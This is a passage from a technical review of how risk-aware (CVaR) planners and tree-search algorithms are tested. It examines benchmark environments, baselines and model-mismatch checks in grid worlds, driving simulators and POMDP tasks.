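With those figures, the shortcut returns 2 when it succeeds and about −20.5 after a fall. Its mean is about 1.1, against 0 for the safe route, and its static CVaR at q = 0.05 is about −16. Its nested CVaR, which the risk-aware planners estimate, is about −12, so both CVaRs favour the safe route. By the reasoning in the two-route example, the objectives conflict when the probability of a fall is between about 0.4 and 8.9 per cent, and 4 per cent is well within that range. A batch of 200 episodes will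 almost always contain some falls. Of the five environments in Trinh and colleagues' study, this one comes closest to a fair test of tail risk.

### Two-Level Risky Treasure

Trinh and colleagues seem to have created this environment themselves. The planner first chooses between a guaranteed reward of 2 and a risky branch. On the risky branch, it sees a noisy hint about the treasure, then either aborts for a reward of −1 or proceeds. Proceeding gives 500 with probability 0.4 and −10, the disaster, with probability 0.6.

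Proceeding regardless of the hint has a mean of 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 10 = 194. The bad outcome follows 60 per cent of the time, which matches the published counts of about 120 failures in 200 episodes for the risk-neutral planners. The safe choice has the better CVaR, but few people would call it prudent to give up 192 of that 194 to avoid a loss of 10.

The problem has two levels, but only the first choice matters much for either kind of planner. A risk-neutral planner would abort at the second level only if the hint lowered the chance of success below 1.8 per cent, and even a perfect hint would raise its mean return only from 194 to 199.4. For a risk-aware planner with q up to 0.6, the certain 2 is better however accurate the hint is, because at least 60 per cent of episodes on the risky branch end at −1 or −10.

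### Grid-World-Hazard

Zhang and colleagues treat reward and cost separately. Their agent starts in the upper-left corner of a grid and has to reach the lower-right corner. The disaster is entering a hazard cell. These cells are placed at random, and each adds a one-time cost of 1. The horizon is 25 steps, and the cost budget is 5, applied to the worst tenth of episodes. They say they chose the grid because its best policy is tractable and its sparse hazards resemble rare, catastrophic events.

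The description of the grid gives no probability of slipping or of any other random movement. If every move goes as planned, the agent enters one of the map's rare hazards only when its planned route includes it, and a given route over a given map always costs the same. The route's mean cost, CVaR and worst case are then equal, so a limit on the average cost is equivalent to a limit on the tail. Costs can still vary between episodes, but only because the map changes or the search makes different choices.

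If the grid is deterministic, staying within the budget would show that a planner takes cost into account, which is worth checking but is a different ability from handling risk. The grid experiment compares the planner only with ordinary MCTS, which ignores cost. A planner that limits average cost would be a more informative baseline, and it should do equally well on a deterministic grid.

A planner may also be able to avoid every hazard without taking a longer route. An illustrative 10 by 10 grid has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners, and if hazards are sparse, some of those routes will usually avoid all of them. The budget is loose for a test about catastrophes, since a plan that steps on five hazards in every episode stays within it.

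A small change would make the grid a test of tail risk. Suppose the quickest route passes a slope where the agent has a 10 per cent chance of sliding into a patch of ten hazard cells. The average cost is 1, well within the budget, but the worst tenth of episodes cost 10, twice the budget.

### Levels of caution and the overall result

In four of Trinh and colleagues' environments, the safe option is the right choice at every tail fraction q they tried, from 0.05 to 0.25. It has the best static CVaR for any q below about 0.97 in the maze, 0.7 on a single stretch of road, 0.61 in Risky Treasure and 0.45 on the cliff. (The figures for the maze and the cliff assume that the risky path saves two steps.) Tuning q within that range could make the search easier or harder but could not change the correct answer, so these environments cannot show how cautious a planner is.

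None of the four includes a setting where caution is wasteful, such as a cliff with a 0.01 per cent chance of wind, so a program that always took the safe option would choose correctly every time. The 2021 versions of the betting game and the road network are better in this respect, because their best plans differ between q = 0.2 and q = 0.03.

All six environments have adjustable parameters, but the three studies ran each version at only one setting of its rules. The table therefore omits the criterion on varying the difficulty and covers the other six criteria. "Adapted" marks the versions that Trinh and colleagues used.

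| Environment | Do the objectives conflict? | Price of safety, in mean return | Does choice decide the tail? | How often the disaster follows the risky choice | Reward and cost separate? | Correct answer known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting Game, 2021 | Yes | About 15 at q = 0.2 | Yes | 11% | No | Nearly exact |
| Betting Game, adapted | Only if a round is lost 12.5–50% of the time | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes |
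| Road network, 2021 | Yes | 2.9 per stretch | Yes | 17% per stretch | No | No |
| Road network, adapted | Weakly, between street and lane | 0.6 per stretch | Yes | 40% per stretch | No | Yes |
| Guarded Maze, adapted | Yes | Probably 2 | Yes | About 30% | No | Yes |
| Risky Shortcut Gridworld | Yes | About 1 | Yes | About 4% | No | Yes |
| Two-Level Risky Treasure | Yes | 192 | Yes | 60% | No | Yes |
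| Grid-World-Hazard | Not if movement is deterministic | Possibly none | Yes | No chance event described | Yes | Tractable, according to its designers |

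## What do larger simulators add, and what do they make harder?

In the grids and games of the previous section, a researcher can usually list the states, compute the best plan and calculate the probability of disaster from the rules. Traffic and robotics are harder because other drivers respond to the planner, positions and speeds vary continuously, sensors miss things, and the planner's model is only roughly right. Larger simulators include some of these difficulties.

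Larger simulators lack much of what made the small environments good tests. Five actions over 20 steps already allow about 95 trillion sequences, so nobody can check a planner against the best possible answer. The probability of a crash depends on how the planner drives, so a designer can't directly set it within the range where risk-neutral and risk-aware planners choose different actions. The designer also has to choose the penalty for a near miss or a drift out of the lane.

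### Rule-driven traffic in highway-env

Zhang and colleagues followed their hazard grid with highway-env, a two-dimensional driving simulator, where they compared seven algorithms in four scenarios: a highway (four lanes by default), an intersection, a roundabout and a racetrack. At each step the planner changes lane left or right, speeds up, slows down or does nothing. It plans over a horizon of 20 steps.

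The other cars drive at 20 to 40 metres per second and follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration to

A · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here A is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap to the car ahead, and s* the gap its driver wants, which is larger when the car is moving fast or closing in on the car ahead. On an open road the car accelerates towards v₀. As the gap shrinks, the last term grows large enough to make the car brake.

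With traffic like this, a planner can create danger for itself, such as by cutting in ahead of a faster car. But IDM drivers are always attentive, and the formula has no random term. Unless the designer adds randomness elsewhere, only the starting positions and speeds are random. Some starting scenes may then lead to bad outcomes whatever the planner does, and these can make up the tail, as the storm did in the two-route example. A planner that searches in an exact copy of the simulator can also compute in advance what every other car will do.

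Before comparing planners, a tester can use two fixed drivers to check whether a scenario has a trade-off between mean return and CVaR. One driver always overtakes, and the other stays well behind slower traffic. The scenario passes if the driver that overtakes has the better mean return and the driver that stays behind has the better CVaR.

The cost needs the same scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues give a crash a cost of 1 and lesser faults, such as leaving the lane, smaller costs, then cap the total at 1 per step. Their cost budget is 4, a fifth of the 20-step horizon. If an episode ends when the car crashes, a planner could crash in every episode, adding a cost of 1 each time, and stay well within the budget. A planner that never crashed but drifted at a cost of 0.25 per step would reach 5 and exceed it. The reward also includes a score for staying in lane, so reward and cost partly measure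 the same thing.

### Hidden state in the POMDP environments

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost with Performance Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) tests planners without giving them their exact location. Each planner keeps a belief, which here is a set of 200 possible states, called particles, each weighted by how well it fits the observations. The table lists the four environments. The average effects are calculated from the published probabilities.

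| Environment | Task | Danger | Average effect | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | Reach a goal in a 5 × 5 area | Obstacles: −400 with probability 0.1 | −40 | 50 |
| PushPOMDP | Push an object to a goal in a 7 × 7 area | Obstacle: −50 with probability 0.1 | −5 | 30 |
| ContinuousLaserTag | Chase a moving opponent | Two areas: −90 with probability 0.1, otherwise +10 | 0 | 50 |
| PacMan | Evade two ghosts on a 7 × 7 grid | Ghost collision: −100 with probability 0.2 | −20 | 50 |

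The designer still sets the odds of each penalty, an advantage these environments share with the small grids, but no longer sets how often a plan runs into danger. In ContinuousLaserTag, one step in a dangerous area carries a 10 per cent chance of losing 90, and five steps carry a 41 per cent chance of losing 90 at least once. The areas have an average effect of zero, so a risk-neutral planner has no reason to avoid them, and the only drawback of avoiding them is a longer route. In LightDark, even a risk-neutral planner should go around an obstacle if the detour loses less than 40.

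Hidden state also adds a kind of risk that a visible grid doesn't have. Suppose that 10 of 200 equally weighted particles lie on an obstacle with a cost of 100, and the rest have a cost of 0. The average cost over the belief is 5. The worst tenth of the belief is 20 particles, half of them on the obstacle, so the CVaR at q = 0.1 is 50. Pariente and Indelman's new planners use this CVaR as the cost of each step, then add up the steps and average over possible futures. This objective is neither static nor nested CVaR, and Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that it can understate the risk of a whole episode when bad steps tend to occur together.

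They compute their main score from the same belief the planner used to choose its actions, which is a weakness in any test with hidden state. If every particle has drifted to the wrong side of an obstacle, the score shows no danger while the robot drives into the obstacle. They also count encounters with danger and report the static CVaR of the return. A count taken from the true state doesn't depend on the belief, so it is more reliable where it disagrees with the main score.

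Pariente and Indelman built the four environments in POMDPPlanners, their own open-source package, which let them run six planners with the same simulators, particle count and four-second limit per step.

### Cost signals in Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium is a collection of robot tasks in a physics simulator. The environment returns a cost as well as a reward at every step, so a tester can measure the tail of the cost without extracting it from the return. In the navigation tasks, a robot reaches a goal, presses a button or pushes a box among hazard zones, fragile vases and moving obstacles. In the velocity tasks, a walking robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit.

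Such a cost mostly counts steps spent breaking a rule, so a total of 25 could mean one long stay in a hazard zone or 25 brief contacts. This measure suits a planner with a cost budget better than a study of rare disasters, since a plan can accumulate a high cost without any catastrophic event. The robots' actions are also continuous, so a tree search can't try them all and has to sample them.

### Recorded traffic in nuPlan

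nuPlan tests driving planners on scenes from recorded traffic, in three ways. The open-loop score compares the planned path with what the human driver did. In the non-reactive closed-loop test, the planner drives while the other cars replay their recorded movements, even if the planner is now in their way. In the reactive test, the other cars respond. Separate scores cover collisions, time to collision, staying on the road, comfort, progress and speed.

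Kim and Choi, in *CARE Planner*, use nuPlan to test a planner that learns from human driving and takes tail risk into account during training. Their neural network proposes several paths for the car. For each path, they compute a risk z at every step, which is close to zero when other vehicles are far away and grows as the gap closes. They then calculate

r = (1/(qT)) · Σ max(z − v, 0)

where T is the number of steps and v is the VaR of the step risks at tail fraction q. Training shifts probability away from paths with a high r. When driving, the planner takes the path to which it gives the highest probability.

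This measures the tail over the steps of one path, whereas CVaR of return measures it over episodes. It also subtracts v, so a path that is equally dangerous at every step has no tail risk. In an invented example with 20-step paths and q = 0.1, a path with a risk of 5 at every step has v = 5 and r = 0, while a path with a risk of 0 for 18 steps and 1 for two has v = 0 and r = 1. The imitation part of the training probably prevents the worst cases, since human drivers rarely stay that close for long.

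Kim and Choi test on two sets of 261 scenarios, one random and one hard. On the random set, CARE's reactive score is 82.52, compared with 74.48 for the basic network. The table gives scores on the hard set, where higher is better. PlanTF is an earlier planner by other researchers, and CAR is Kim and Choi's earlier planner, without the risk module.

| Planner | Non-reactive score | Reactive score | Collision score, reactive | Progress score, reactive |
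|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 65.30 | 53.11 | 88.11 | 72.79 |
| PlanTF | 70.03 | 59.83 | 85.84 | 84.55 |
| CAR | 69.48 | 64.64 | 90.63 | 84.28 |
| Basic network + risk module | 69.65 | 59.73 | 89.52 | 81.61 |
| CARE (CAR + risk module) | 72.65 | 67.17 | 92.03 | 84.55 |

The risk module improves the overall scores of both networks it is added to. In the basic network, the collision score rises by only 1.4 points while progress rises by 8.8, so most of the gain may have little to do with avoiding disasters. In CAR, the collision score also rises by 1.4 points, which equals fewer than four of the 261 scenarios if all count equally. The table gives no error bars. Kim and Choi write that CARE slightly lowers the open-loop score compared with CAR, but their figures for the hard set show a rise from 86.31 to 87.76.

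All these scores are averages over scenarios, so they don't measure the tail directly. A tester with the individual results could average the worst tenth (26 scenarios), but that would measure how a planner does in the hardest recorded scenes, not how badly it might do by chance in any one of them.

### A model that the tester can edit

pyRDDLGym turns a written description of a planning problem into a simulator. The description lists the states, actions, probabilities and rewards in a formal language, RDDL, so a tester can read the source of the risk and change it.

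RAPTOR is a risk-aware planner available for it. *A Distributional Framework for Risk-Sensitive End-to-End Planning in Continuous MDPs*, by Patton, Jeong and colleagues, describes how RAPTOR differentiates through the model of the environment to find better actions. The planner simulates many episodes at once, computes a risk measure of their returns, works out how a small change in each action or policy setting would affect that measure, and adjusts the settings accordingly. This suits continuous actions, which are difficult to handle with tree search.

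pyRDDLGym's *Risk-aware planning with RAPTOR in JaxPlan*, a tutorial, applies it to a power-generation problem. It trains one policy for the average return and one for CVaR, then runs each for 200 episodes and plots the two distributions. The tutorial concludes that the risk-aware returns are more stable. It gives no CVaR for either policy and trains each with a single random seed, so it is a demonstration more than a comparison. The text describes the tail as the lowest 10 per cent of returns, while the code sets 0.15.

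### RiskZero and models learned from pixels

Every planner that searches in these test beds needs a hand-written simulator. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, removed that requirement by learning a model from experience and running its tree search inside that model. It maximises the average return. Yassin and Wen's *RiskZero* (ICML 2026) extends the approach to risk measures such as CVaR, and they describe it as the first method in the MuZero family to do so.

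RiskZero first turns the screen images into an internal state. From there, one part of the network predicts the next internal state after an action, and others predict whole distributions for the reward, for the return still to come and for the return so far. When the search reaches a new node, it draws samples from these and adds them up:

return so far + rewards along the branch + return after the branch

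It sorts the totals and weights the worst ones according to the risk measure. Because the totals include the return so far, the search estimates the risk of the whole episode and avoids the error of planners that apply a fixed q to the remaining return.

Yassin and Wen tested the method on environments designed for risk-sensitive learning from pixels and on larger combinatorial tasks. *RiskZero* reports that the method consistently outperformed state-of-the-art risk-sensitive baselines and learned from fewer samples. These baselines already account for risk, so they are a harder standard than the risk-neutral ones in Trinh and colleagues' study. Yassin and Wen also found that the method learned from fewer samples with Gumbel planning, a newer search rule, than with the usual MCTS rule.

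RiskZero assumes deterministic dynamics, so it suits tests in which each action leads to one next state and only the rewards are random. A guard who takes a random toll fits this assumption, but wind that sometimes blows an agent off its path does not. RiskZero also considers only stationary policies, whereas the best policy for static CVaR may need to act differently in the same state depending on the return so far.

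Learning the model creates a further difficulty, because MuZero's model has to predict values well but needn't reproduce everything else about the environment. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a model can be good enough for optimal risk-neutral planning but not for risk-sensitive planning. In the two-route example at p = 2 per cent, a model in which the short route always returns 10.76 has exactly the right mean, but its CVaR is also 10.76, while the true CVaR is −0.4. Kastner and colleagues propose one standard for models that works for every risk measure but is intractable, and a practical one for risk measures chosen in advance. RiskZero addresses the same problem by predicting distributions, provided that the training data contain the rare events.

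### Planning with one model and scoring in another

A planner's model can be wrong whether a network learned it or a programmer wrote it. Scoring the planner inside the same model hides the error, because the evaluation episodes contain the same mistake as the search. For example, a planner that maximises CVaR at q = 0.1 might use a model that puts the chance of a fall at 0.25 per cent when it is really 2 per cent.

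| Planning model | Scoring environment | Route chosen | Mean | CVaR, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | Wrong model | Short | 11.85 | 10.45 |
| Wrong model | True environment | Short | 10.76 | −0.4 |
| True environment | True environment | Safe | 10 | 10 |

When the planner's route is scored in its own model, it appears to beat the safe route in the tail. The second row shows what would happen to the robot. The model's error changes the mean by about 1.1 and the tail by about 10.9, ten times as much, because CVaR multiplies an error in the disaster's probability by 1/q. A tester who looked only at averages would miss the harm, since the misled planner has a better mean than the one with the right model.

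Such errors don't cancel out when a planner has many options. The planner tends to choose the options whose danger its model underestimates, because they look best.

The pyRDDLGym tutorial builds its planner from the environment's own model and then scores it in that environment, so it can't reveal this kind of error. But the planner takes its model as a separate input, so a tester could give it one model and score it in an environment where, say, demand for power is more variable. nuPlan already separates the planner's model from the environment to some extent, because a planner's predictions of other cars don't control how those cars move. When the traffic changes from replayed to reactive, CARE loses 5.5 points on the hard set and the basic network loses 12.2. The ranking also changes, with PlanTF ahead of CAR in replayed traffic but almost five points behind it in reactive traffic.

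Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply a related check to learned models in *Concept-Guided Spatial Regularization for World Models in Atari Pong*. They freeze the models of five agents that learned to play Pong, let a policy trained separately from the agent act inside each model, and inspect the resulting video. This policy can reach situations that the original agent avoided, where the model had less training. The check examines the model itself, so it complements a score in the true environment.

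Some planners include protection against model error, and testing them with two models shows whether it works. Zhang and colleagues' second planner, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin to its estimate of tail cost. The margin is proportional to 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to the state, so after 10,000 visits it is a hundredth of its starting size. This makes sense for errors caused by too few samples, but if the simulator itself is wrong, more visits shrink the margin without reducing the error.

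Experimenters choose the size of the mismatch, and a large enough one will make any planner fail. Testing several sizes shows how much error a planner can tolerate. In the example, the planner keeps to the safe route until its model puts the chance of a fall below the 0.32 per cent threshold, about a sixth of the true value.

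## Which planners serve as baselines, and what does beating each one show?

UCT maximises the average return, so when a risk-aware planner beats it on CVaR, the result shows that the tail matters in that environment. It doesn't show that the planner handles the tail well, because a much cruder method might have beaten UCT too. Supporting that stronger claim requires a comparison with baselines that also account for risk.

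### Risk-neutral search

UCT values a state by the average return of every simulation that passed through it, including those that tried a bad action there. MaxUCT uses the value of the best action instead. PowerUCT uses a power mean with exponent m:

V(s) = [ Σ (N(s, a) / N(s)) · Q(s, a)^m ]^(1/m), summed over the actions a

This equals the ordinary average at m = 1 and approaches the maximum as m grows. If a search has tried two actions equally often and found average returns of 4 and 10, UCT estimates the state's value as 7, PowerUCT with m = 2 as about 7.6, and MaxUCT as 10.

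Trinh and colleagues use UCT and its two variants as baselines. Including the variants addresses the objection that UCT lost only because its averages rise slowly after the search finds something good. But all three planners look for the plan with the best mean return, so beating all of them is hardly better evidence about risk than beating one.

When the state is hidden and observations are continuous, almost every simulation produces a new observation, so an ordinary search tree would not grow past its first level. POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, the risk-neutral baselines in Pariente and Indelman's work on nested CVaR, solve this with progressive widening. A node visited N times may add a new child only while it has at most k · N^b children, where b is below 1. Otherwise the search returns to an existing child. With k = 1 and b = 0.5, a node has about 10 children after 100 visits. In each simulation,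 POMCPOW sends a single possible state down the tree, while PFT-DPW sends a set of possible states, called particles. Both planners average the results.

A stronger risk-neutral baseline would be UCT with a heavier penalty for the disaster. In the two-route example, suppose the loss from a fall is multiplied by ten during the search, so that a fall returns 12 − 620 = −608. The short route's mean is then 12 − 620p, which equals its CVaR at q = 0.1 for any p up to 10 per cent. UCT with this penalty would make the same choices as the CVaR planner, without needing a histogram or new theory.

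The penalty works because the example has a single disaster that the designer can label. In the road network, a bad trip can be the sum of several slow stretches, with no single event to penalise. An environment like that can test whether a risk measure does better than a penalty. None of the studies by Trinh and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues or Pariente and Indelman reports a baseline that uses such a penalty.

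### Search that limits average cost

The next family keeps reward and cost apart and limits the average cost. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, estimate both quantities for each action and choose by

reward estimate − λ · cost estimate + exploration bonus

The multiplier λ is the amount of reward the planner subtracts for each unit of cost. It rises when the estimated cost at the root exceeds the budget and falls otherwise. Suppose again that the short route earns 12 with an average cost of 0.02, and the safe route earns 10 with a cost of 0. After the subtraction, the short route scores higher if λ is below 100. With a budget of 0.01, λ settles near 100, and the best plan takes the short route half the time, for an average reward of 11.

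C-MCTS (Parthasarathy et al., 2023) moves most of the work to a training phase, in which it trains a "safety critic", a network that predicts cost. During the search, it prunes actions that are predicted to exceed the cost budget. Threshold UCT (Kurečka et al., 2025) estimates a Pareto curve at each node, which is the set of pairs of average reward and average cost in which neither can improve without worsening the other. It then uses the curve to choose an action that fits the remaining budget.

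Zhang and colleagues compare their planners with a baseline labelled C-MCTS, but they also use that name for constrained tree search in general. They don't say which algorithm they ran, so readers can't tell whether the baseline had a trained critic, a multiplier or neither. They also credit the safety critic to Lee and colleagues, whose method is the multiplier search above, and describe Threshold UCT as pruning branches that exceed a hard cap.

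A win over average-cost search can show that a limit on tail cost rules out a tempting plan that a limit on average cost would allow. For that, the budget has to lie between the plan's average cost and its tail cost, as a budget of 0.1 does here. The tail-aware planner should then earn less reward. CVaR of cost is never below mean cost, so every plan that meets the tail limit also meets the average limit, and the best reward under the tail limit can't be higher. If a tail-aware planner wins on reward as well as tail cost, as Zhang and colleagues' planners do in traffic, the difference in constraints can't explain the whole result, and the baseline must have searched less well or solved a different problem.

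### Risk-aware search with a utility function

In their 2022 paper on risk-aware tree search, Hayes and colleagues apply a non-linear utility to the total return of an episode, including rewards already received. With the square root as the utility, a certain return of 5 has a utility of 2.24, while a coin flip between 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 1.58, so the planner chooses the certain 5. The planner explores by Thompson sampling, which means it keeps a distribution over its estimate for each action, draws a value from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw.

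The entropic risk measure fits tree search well because it breaks down into steps. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) uses it for goals that depend on how often an agent visits each state. In one example, a robot should spend its time evenly across three rooms, but the way into the third may damage it beyond repair. A cautious robot alternates between the two safe rooms, while a bolder one tries the third and sometimes covers all three.

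Their method adds the visit frequencies so far to the state, which turns the problem into one that MCTS can solve. The search has to stop at some horizon H, and they prove that stopping there adds at most 8Lγ^H to the error, where L measures how strongly the objective depends on visit frequencies. With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, this bound is about 0.04L.

Neither planner has a setting that corresponds exactly to a tail fraction. In the two-route example, an entropic planner with a caution parameter β between about 0.015 and 0.084 makes the same choices as CVaR at q = 0.1, both at p = 0.1 per cent and at p = 2 per cent. With β = 1, it would avoid the short route in both cases and look far too cautious. Anyone using an entropic planner as a baseline on CVaR should therefore first tune β for the best CVaR.

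### Risk-aware search with an adversary

Rigter and colleagues' 2021 planner uses an equivalent definition of static CVaR, as the lowest mean return an adversary could cause by making bad outcomes more likely, if it can't multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/q. At q = 0.1, the adversary can raise a 2 per cent chance of a fall to 20 per cent. The short route's mean return is then 12 − 62 × 0.2 = −0.4, which is its CVaR.

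The tree search is therefore a game in which the planner chooses actions and the adversary shifts probabilities. The adversary has one budget for the whole episode, so the more it worsens one step, the less it can worsen later ones. It has a continuous range of moves, which the search adds gradually, using an optimisation method to suggest harmful ones. The planner also starts without the true probabilities, so the adversary can exploit that uncertainty as well as chance. A win over this planner by one that is given the true probabilities would show little, because the winner had more information.

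### CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS

Zhang and colleagues' first planner, CVaR-MCTS, replaces the average cost in a multiplier search with the tail cost. With a single kind of cost, it chooses the action with the largest

U(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β_R · g − λ · ( CVaR(s, a) + β_C · g − B )

where g = √( ln N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) ) is large for rarely tried actions, B is the remaining cost budget, and CVaR(s, a) is the tail cost estimated from simulations. They describe the terms with β_R and β_C as optimism bonuses for reward and cost. But the second one sits inside the bracket that the formula subtracts, so it makes a rarely tried action look more expensive. The net bonus is (β_R − λβ_C) · g. Their proofs set both constants to √2, and with those values the bonus vanishes at λ = 1 and becomes a penalty above it. A search that has raised λ because its plans are too dangerous would then avoid the untried actions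 that might be safer.

After each simulation, the planner updates two quantities:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (CVaR − B)), where η is a step size

B ← B − CVaR(s, a)

The multiplier's update is standard, but the budget's update is odd if taken literally, because it subtracts the estimated tail cost again on every pass. With a budget of 5 and a steady tail cost of 1, B reaches zero after five passes, and λ then rises without limit even though the tail cost is only a fifth of the original budget. The code presumably resets the budget somewhere. If it doesn't, the planner gradually becomes one that only minimises cost.

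W-MCTS adds the safety margin described earlier. To derive it, Zhang and colleagues consider every distribution within a distance ε of the estimate, measured by the Wasserstein distance: the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. CVaR can change by at most ε/q within that set, so the planner uses

CVaR(s, a) + L · ε₀ / √N(s)

in place of CVaR(s, a), with L = 1/q, which is 10 at q = 0.1. However, N(s) counts visits to the state, so the added margin is the same for every action there. If two actions have tail costs of 2 and 3 and the margin is 1, the planner compares 3 with 4 and makes the same choice as before. As printed, the selection rule therefore makes W-MCTS and CVaR-MCTS choose alike whenever they have the same estimates and the same λ.

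The margin could still have an effect if it also enters the update of λ, or if the code counts visits to the action, as Zhang and colleagues do in their proof of the regret bound. They write that they don't use knowledge of ε₀ in their experiments, but don't say what they used instead. Until someone checks which version the experiments used, it is hard to attribute any advantage of W-MCTS over CVaR-MCTS to the Wasserstein term.

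An unrelated planner, Dam and colleagues' 2025 W-MCTS, has the same name. It models each node's value as a normal distribution and combines these distributions with a kind of average based on the Wasserstein distance. It has no cost budget or tail constraint. Trinh and colleagues, whose study shares an author with that paper, point out the name clash. Tables that list "W-MCTS" need to distinguish the two.

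### CATSO and PATSO

Trinh and colleagues' two planners, CATSO and PATSO, store a histogram of sampled values for each action, where a sample is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. To choose an action, they follow these steps:

1. Draw random weights for the bars of each histogram. The weights stay close to the observed frequencies when an action has many samples and vary widely when it has few.
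2. Compute the CVaR of each reweighted histogram.
3. Add the bonus C · N(s)^(1/4) / √N(s, a) and take the action with the largest total.

After 10,000 visits to a state, this bonus is about 3.3 times as large as UCT's with the same constant, so the search spreads its simulations more widely.

The value passed up the tree is an average over actions, weighted by visits:

V(s) = Σ (N(s, a) / N(s)) · CVaR_q(s, a)

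If 90 visits went to an action with a CVaR of 10 and 10 visits went to one with a CVaR of −40, the state's value is 5. The poor action counts for less as the search selects it less often. Because the planner takes a CVaR at every level of the tree, its objective is nested CVaR.

CATSO and PATSO differ in how they build the histogram. CATSO uses a grid of values and starts with one imaginary sample at each grid point. Suppose an action has returned 10 on every visit, and its grid has 100 points from 0 to 10. At q = 0.05, the worst twentieth of the histogram consists entirely of imaginary samples until the action has about 1,900 visits. Even then, its estimated CVaR is only about 5. CATSO can therefore avoid an action for lack of data, and a test that rewards caution will score this as good risk control.

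PATSO starts with no imaginary samples and keeps the real values up to a cap, which was between 32 and 128 in the experiments. When the number of values exceeds the cap, PATSO merges the two closest into their weighted average. A single disastrous value is usually far from the others, so it should be among the last to be merged, but Trinh and colleagues warn that careless merging can distort the tail.

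### Risk-aware search with hidden state

Pariente and Indelman adapt POMCPOW and PFT-DPW to nested CVaR. An action's value becomes its immediate cost plus the CVaR of its children's values, and a belief's value is the lowest value among its actions. At q = 0.1, the CVaR for an action with ten or fewer children equals the value of its worst child. With the widening rule used above (k = 1, b = 0.5), an action has more than ten children only after about 100 visits, so the planner does worst-case planning in thinly explored parts of the tree.

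Pariente and Indelman also change the exploration rule. UCT's bonus is based on a bound for averages, which doesn't hold for the tail, so they derive a new bonus from their own error bound. The new bonus contains a factor of 1/√q, which makes it 3.2 times as large at q = 0.1 as at q = 1. They drop the random rollouts that MCTS normally uses, because CVaR depends on the whole set of outcomes and can't be updated one return at a time like an average.

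To account for the risk of each step's cost, Pariente and Indelman change only the cost and run an existing risk-neutral planner on it. Their bound on the error from sampling possible futures doesn't depend on q, and their bound on the error from representing the belief by particles contains a single factor of 1/q. For nested CVaR, the bound on the sampling error grows like (1/q) to the power of the number of remaining steps. At q = 0.1 with ten steps remaining, that factor is ten billion. A bound that large gives no useful guarantee, though it describes the worst case and actual errors may be far smaller.

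### Trained policies

Zhang and colleagues also compare their planners with TRPO-Lagrange and CPPO, which don't search when they act. TRPO trains a neural network policy over many episodes and limits how much each update can change it. The Lagrangian version adds a multiplier on the average cost, much like the one in Lee and colleagues' search. Researchers have used the name CPPO both for a version of PPO that constrains CVaR and for one that constrains average cost. Zhang and colleagues don't say which they ran, so it isn't clear whether either trained baseline accounted for tail risk.

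A planner that beats a trained policy has usually had a large advantage, because it can simulate the consequences of each action from its exact situation, while the policy has to rely on what it learned in other situations. In highway-env, an exact simulator nearly lets the planner predict what will happen, so beating the policy may be better evidence for the value of looking ahead than for the control of risk.

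The two also use computation at different times. A planner that runs 1,000 simulations of up to 20 steps before each of 20 decisions uses up to 400,000 simulated steps in one episode. Training a policy on a million steps takes fewer than the planner can use in three episodes, and the trained policy then needs almost no computation to act. It is still a useful baseline for deciding what to deploy, as long as the comparison states how many simulated steps each one used.

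### Exact solvers

An exact solver shows how much room for improvement remains. Nothing can beat it on its own objective, so if a planner seems to, the cause is sampling noise, a bug or a mismatch in objectives. For nested CVaR, the solver works backwards from the last step and computes each state's value from its successors. Static CVaR needs a different approach, based on the formula

CVaR_q(X) = max over v of { v − (1/q) · E[ max(v − X, 0) ] }

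For any fixed v, the expression in braces is an ordinary average, and a standard method can maximise it if the state includes the return so far. The solver then searches for the best v. Bäuerle and Ott, whose paper supplied the betting game, use this approach.

A popular alternative, from Chow and colleagues in 2015, adds the current tail fraction to the state and adjusts it during the episode. Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that this method can miss the best plan, no matter how finely it divides the range of tail fractions.

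Suppose, for example, that a player who judges choices by CVaR at q = 0.5, the mean of the worst half of outcomes, can take a certain 1 or toss a fair coin. Heads yields 10. Tails leads to a second choice, between a certain 0 and a gamble that yields 20 or −10 with equal probability. If the player would take the 0, the worst half of outcomes after the toss is all zeros, so the CVaR is 0. If the player would gamble, the worst half is equal parts −10 and 10, so the CVaR is again 0. The certain 1 is therefore best.

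The decomposition assigns the toss a value of 2.5. For every possible division of the worst half between heads and tails, it picks the best second choice separately. If the worst half lies entirely on the tails side, the gamble looks best, because it averages 5. If the worst half is split evenly, the certain 0 looks best. The method then takes the value for the least favourable division, but this value assumes that the player can change plans to suit the division, which no real player can do. A solver that relies on the decomposition tosses the coin and gets a CVaR of 0 instead of 1.

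Rigter and colleagues' tree search and the near-exact reference for their betting game both build on this decomposition. The reference's CVaR of 20.77 came from evaluation episodes, so a plan that good exists. But the small gap between the two methods doesn't prove that either came close to the best plan, since both could miss it for the same reason.

### Trivial policies

The baselines that need the least computation do little or no search. One always takes the safe option, and would choose correctly in four of Trinh and colleagues' five environments. A worst-case planner compares only the worst possible outcome of each action and ignores probabilities. In the two-route example, it avoids the staircase even when the chance of a fall is one in a million. To show that it uses probabilities, a risk-aware planner has to beat this baseline when the danger is too unlikely to matter.

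A rule-based driver would fill the same role in traffic. The formula that moves the other cars in highway-env could also drive the tested car with almost no computation, keeping it in its starting lane at a modest desired speed. If a planner can't improve on that driver's reward without a worse tail, its search adds nothing useful there.

Trinh and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Pariente and Indelman (in their nested-CVaR study) used none of these policies as baselines. Running them would take little time and make the published margins much easier to interpret.

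### What has to be equal

A planner can beat even a well-chosen baseline for reasons unrelated to risk. The table shows how three studies set up their comparisons.

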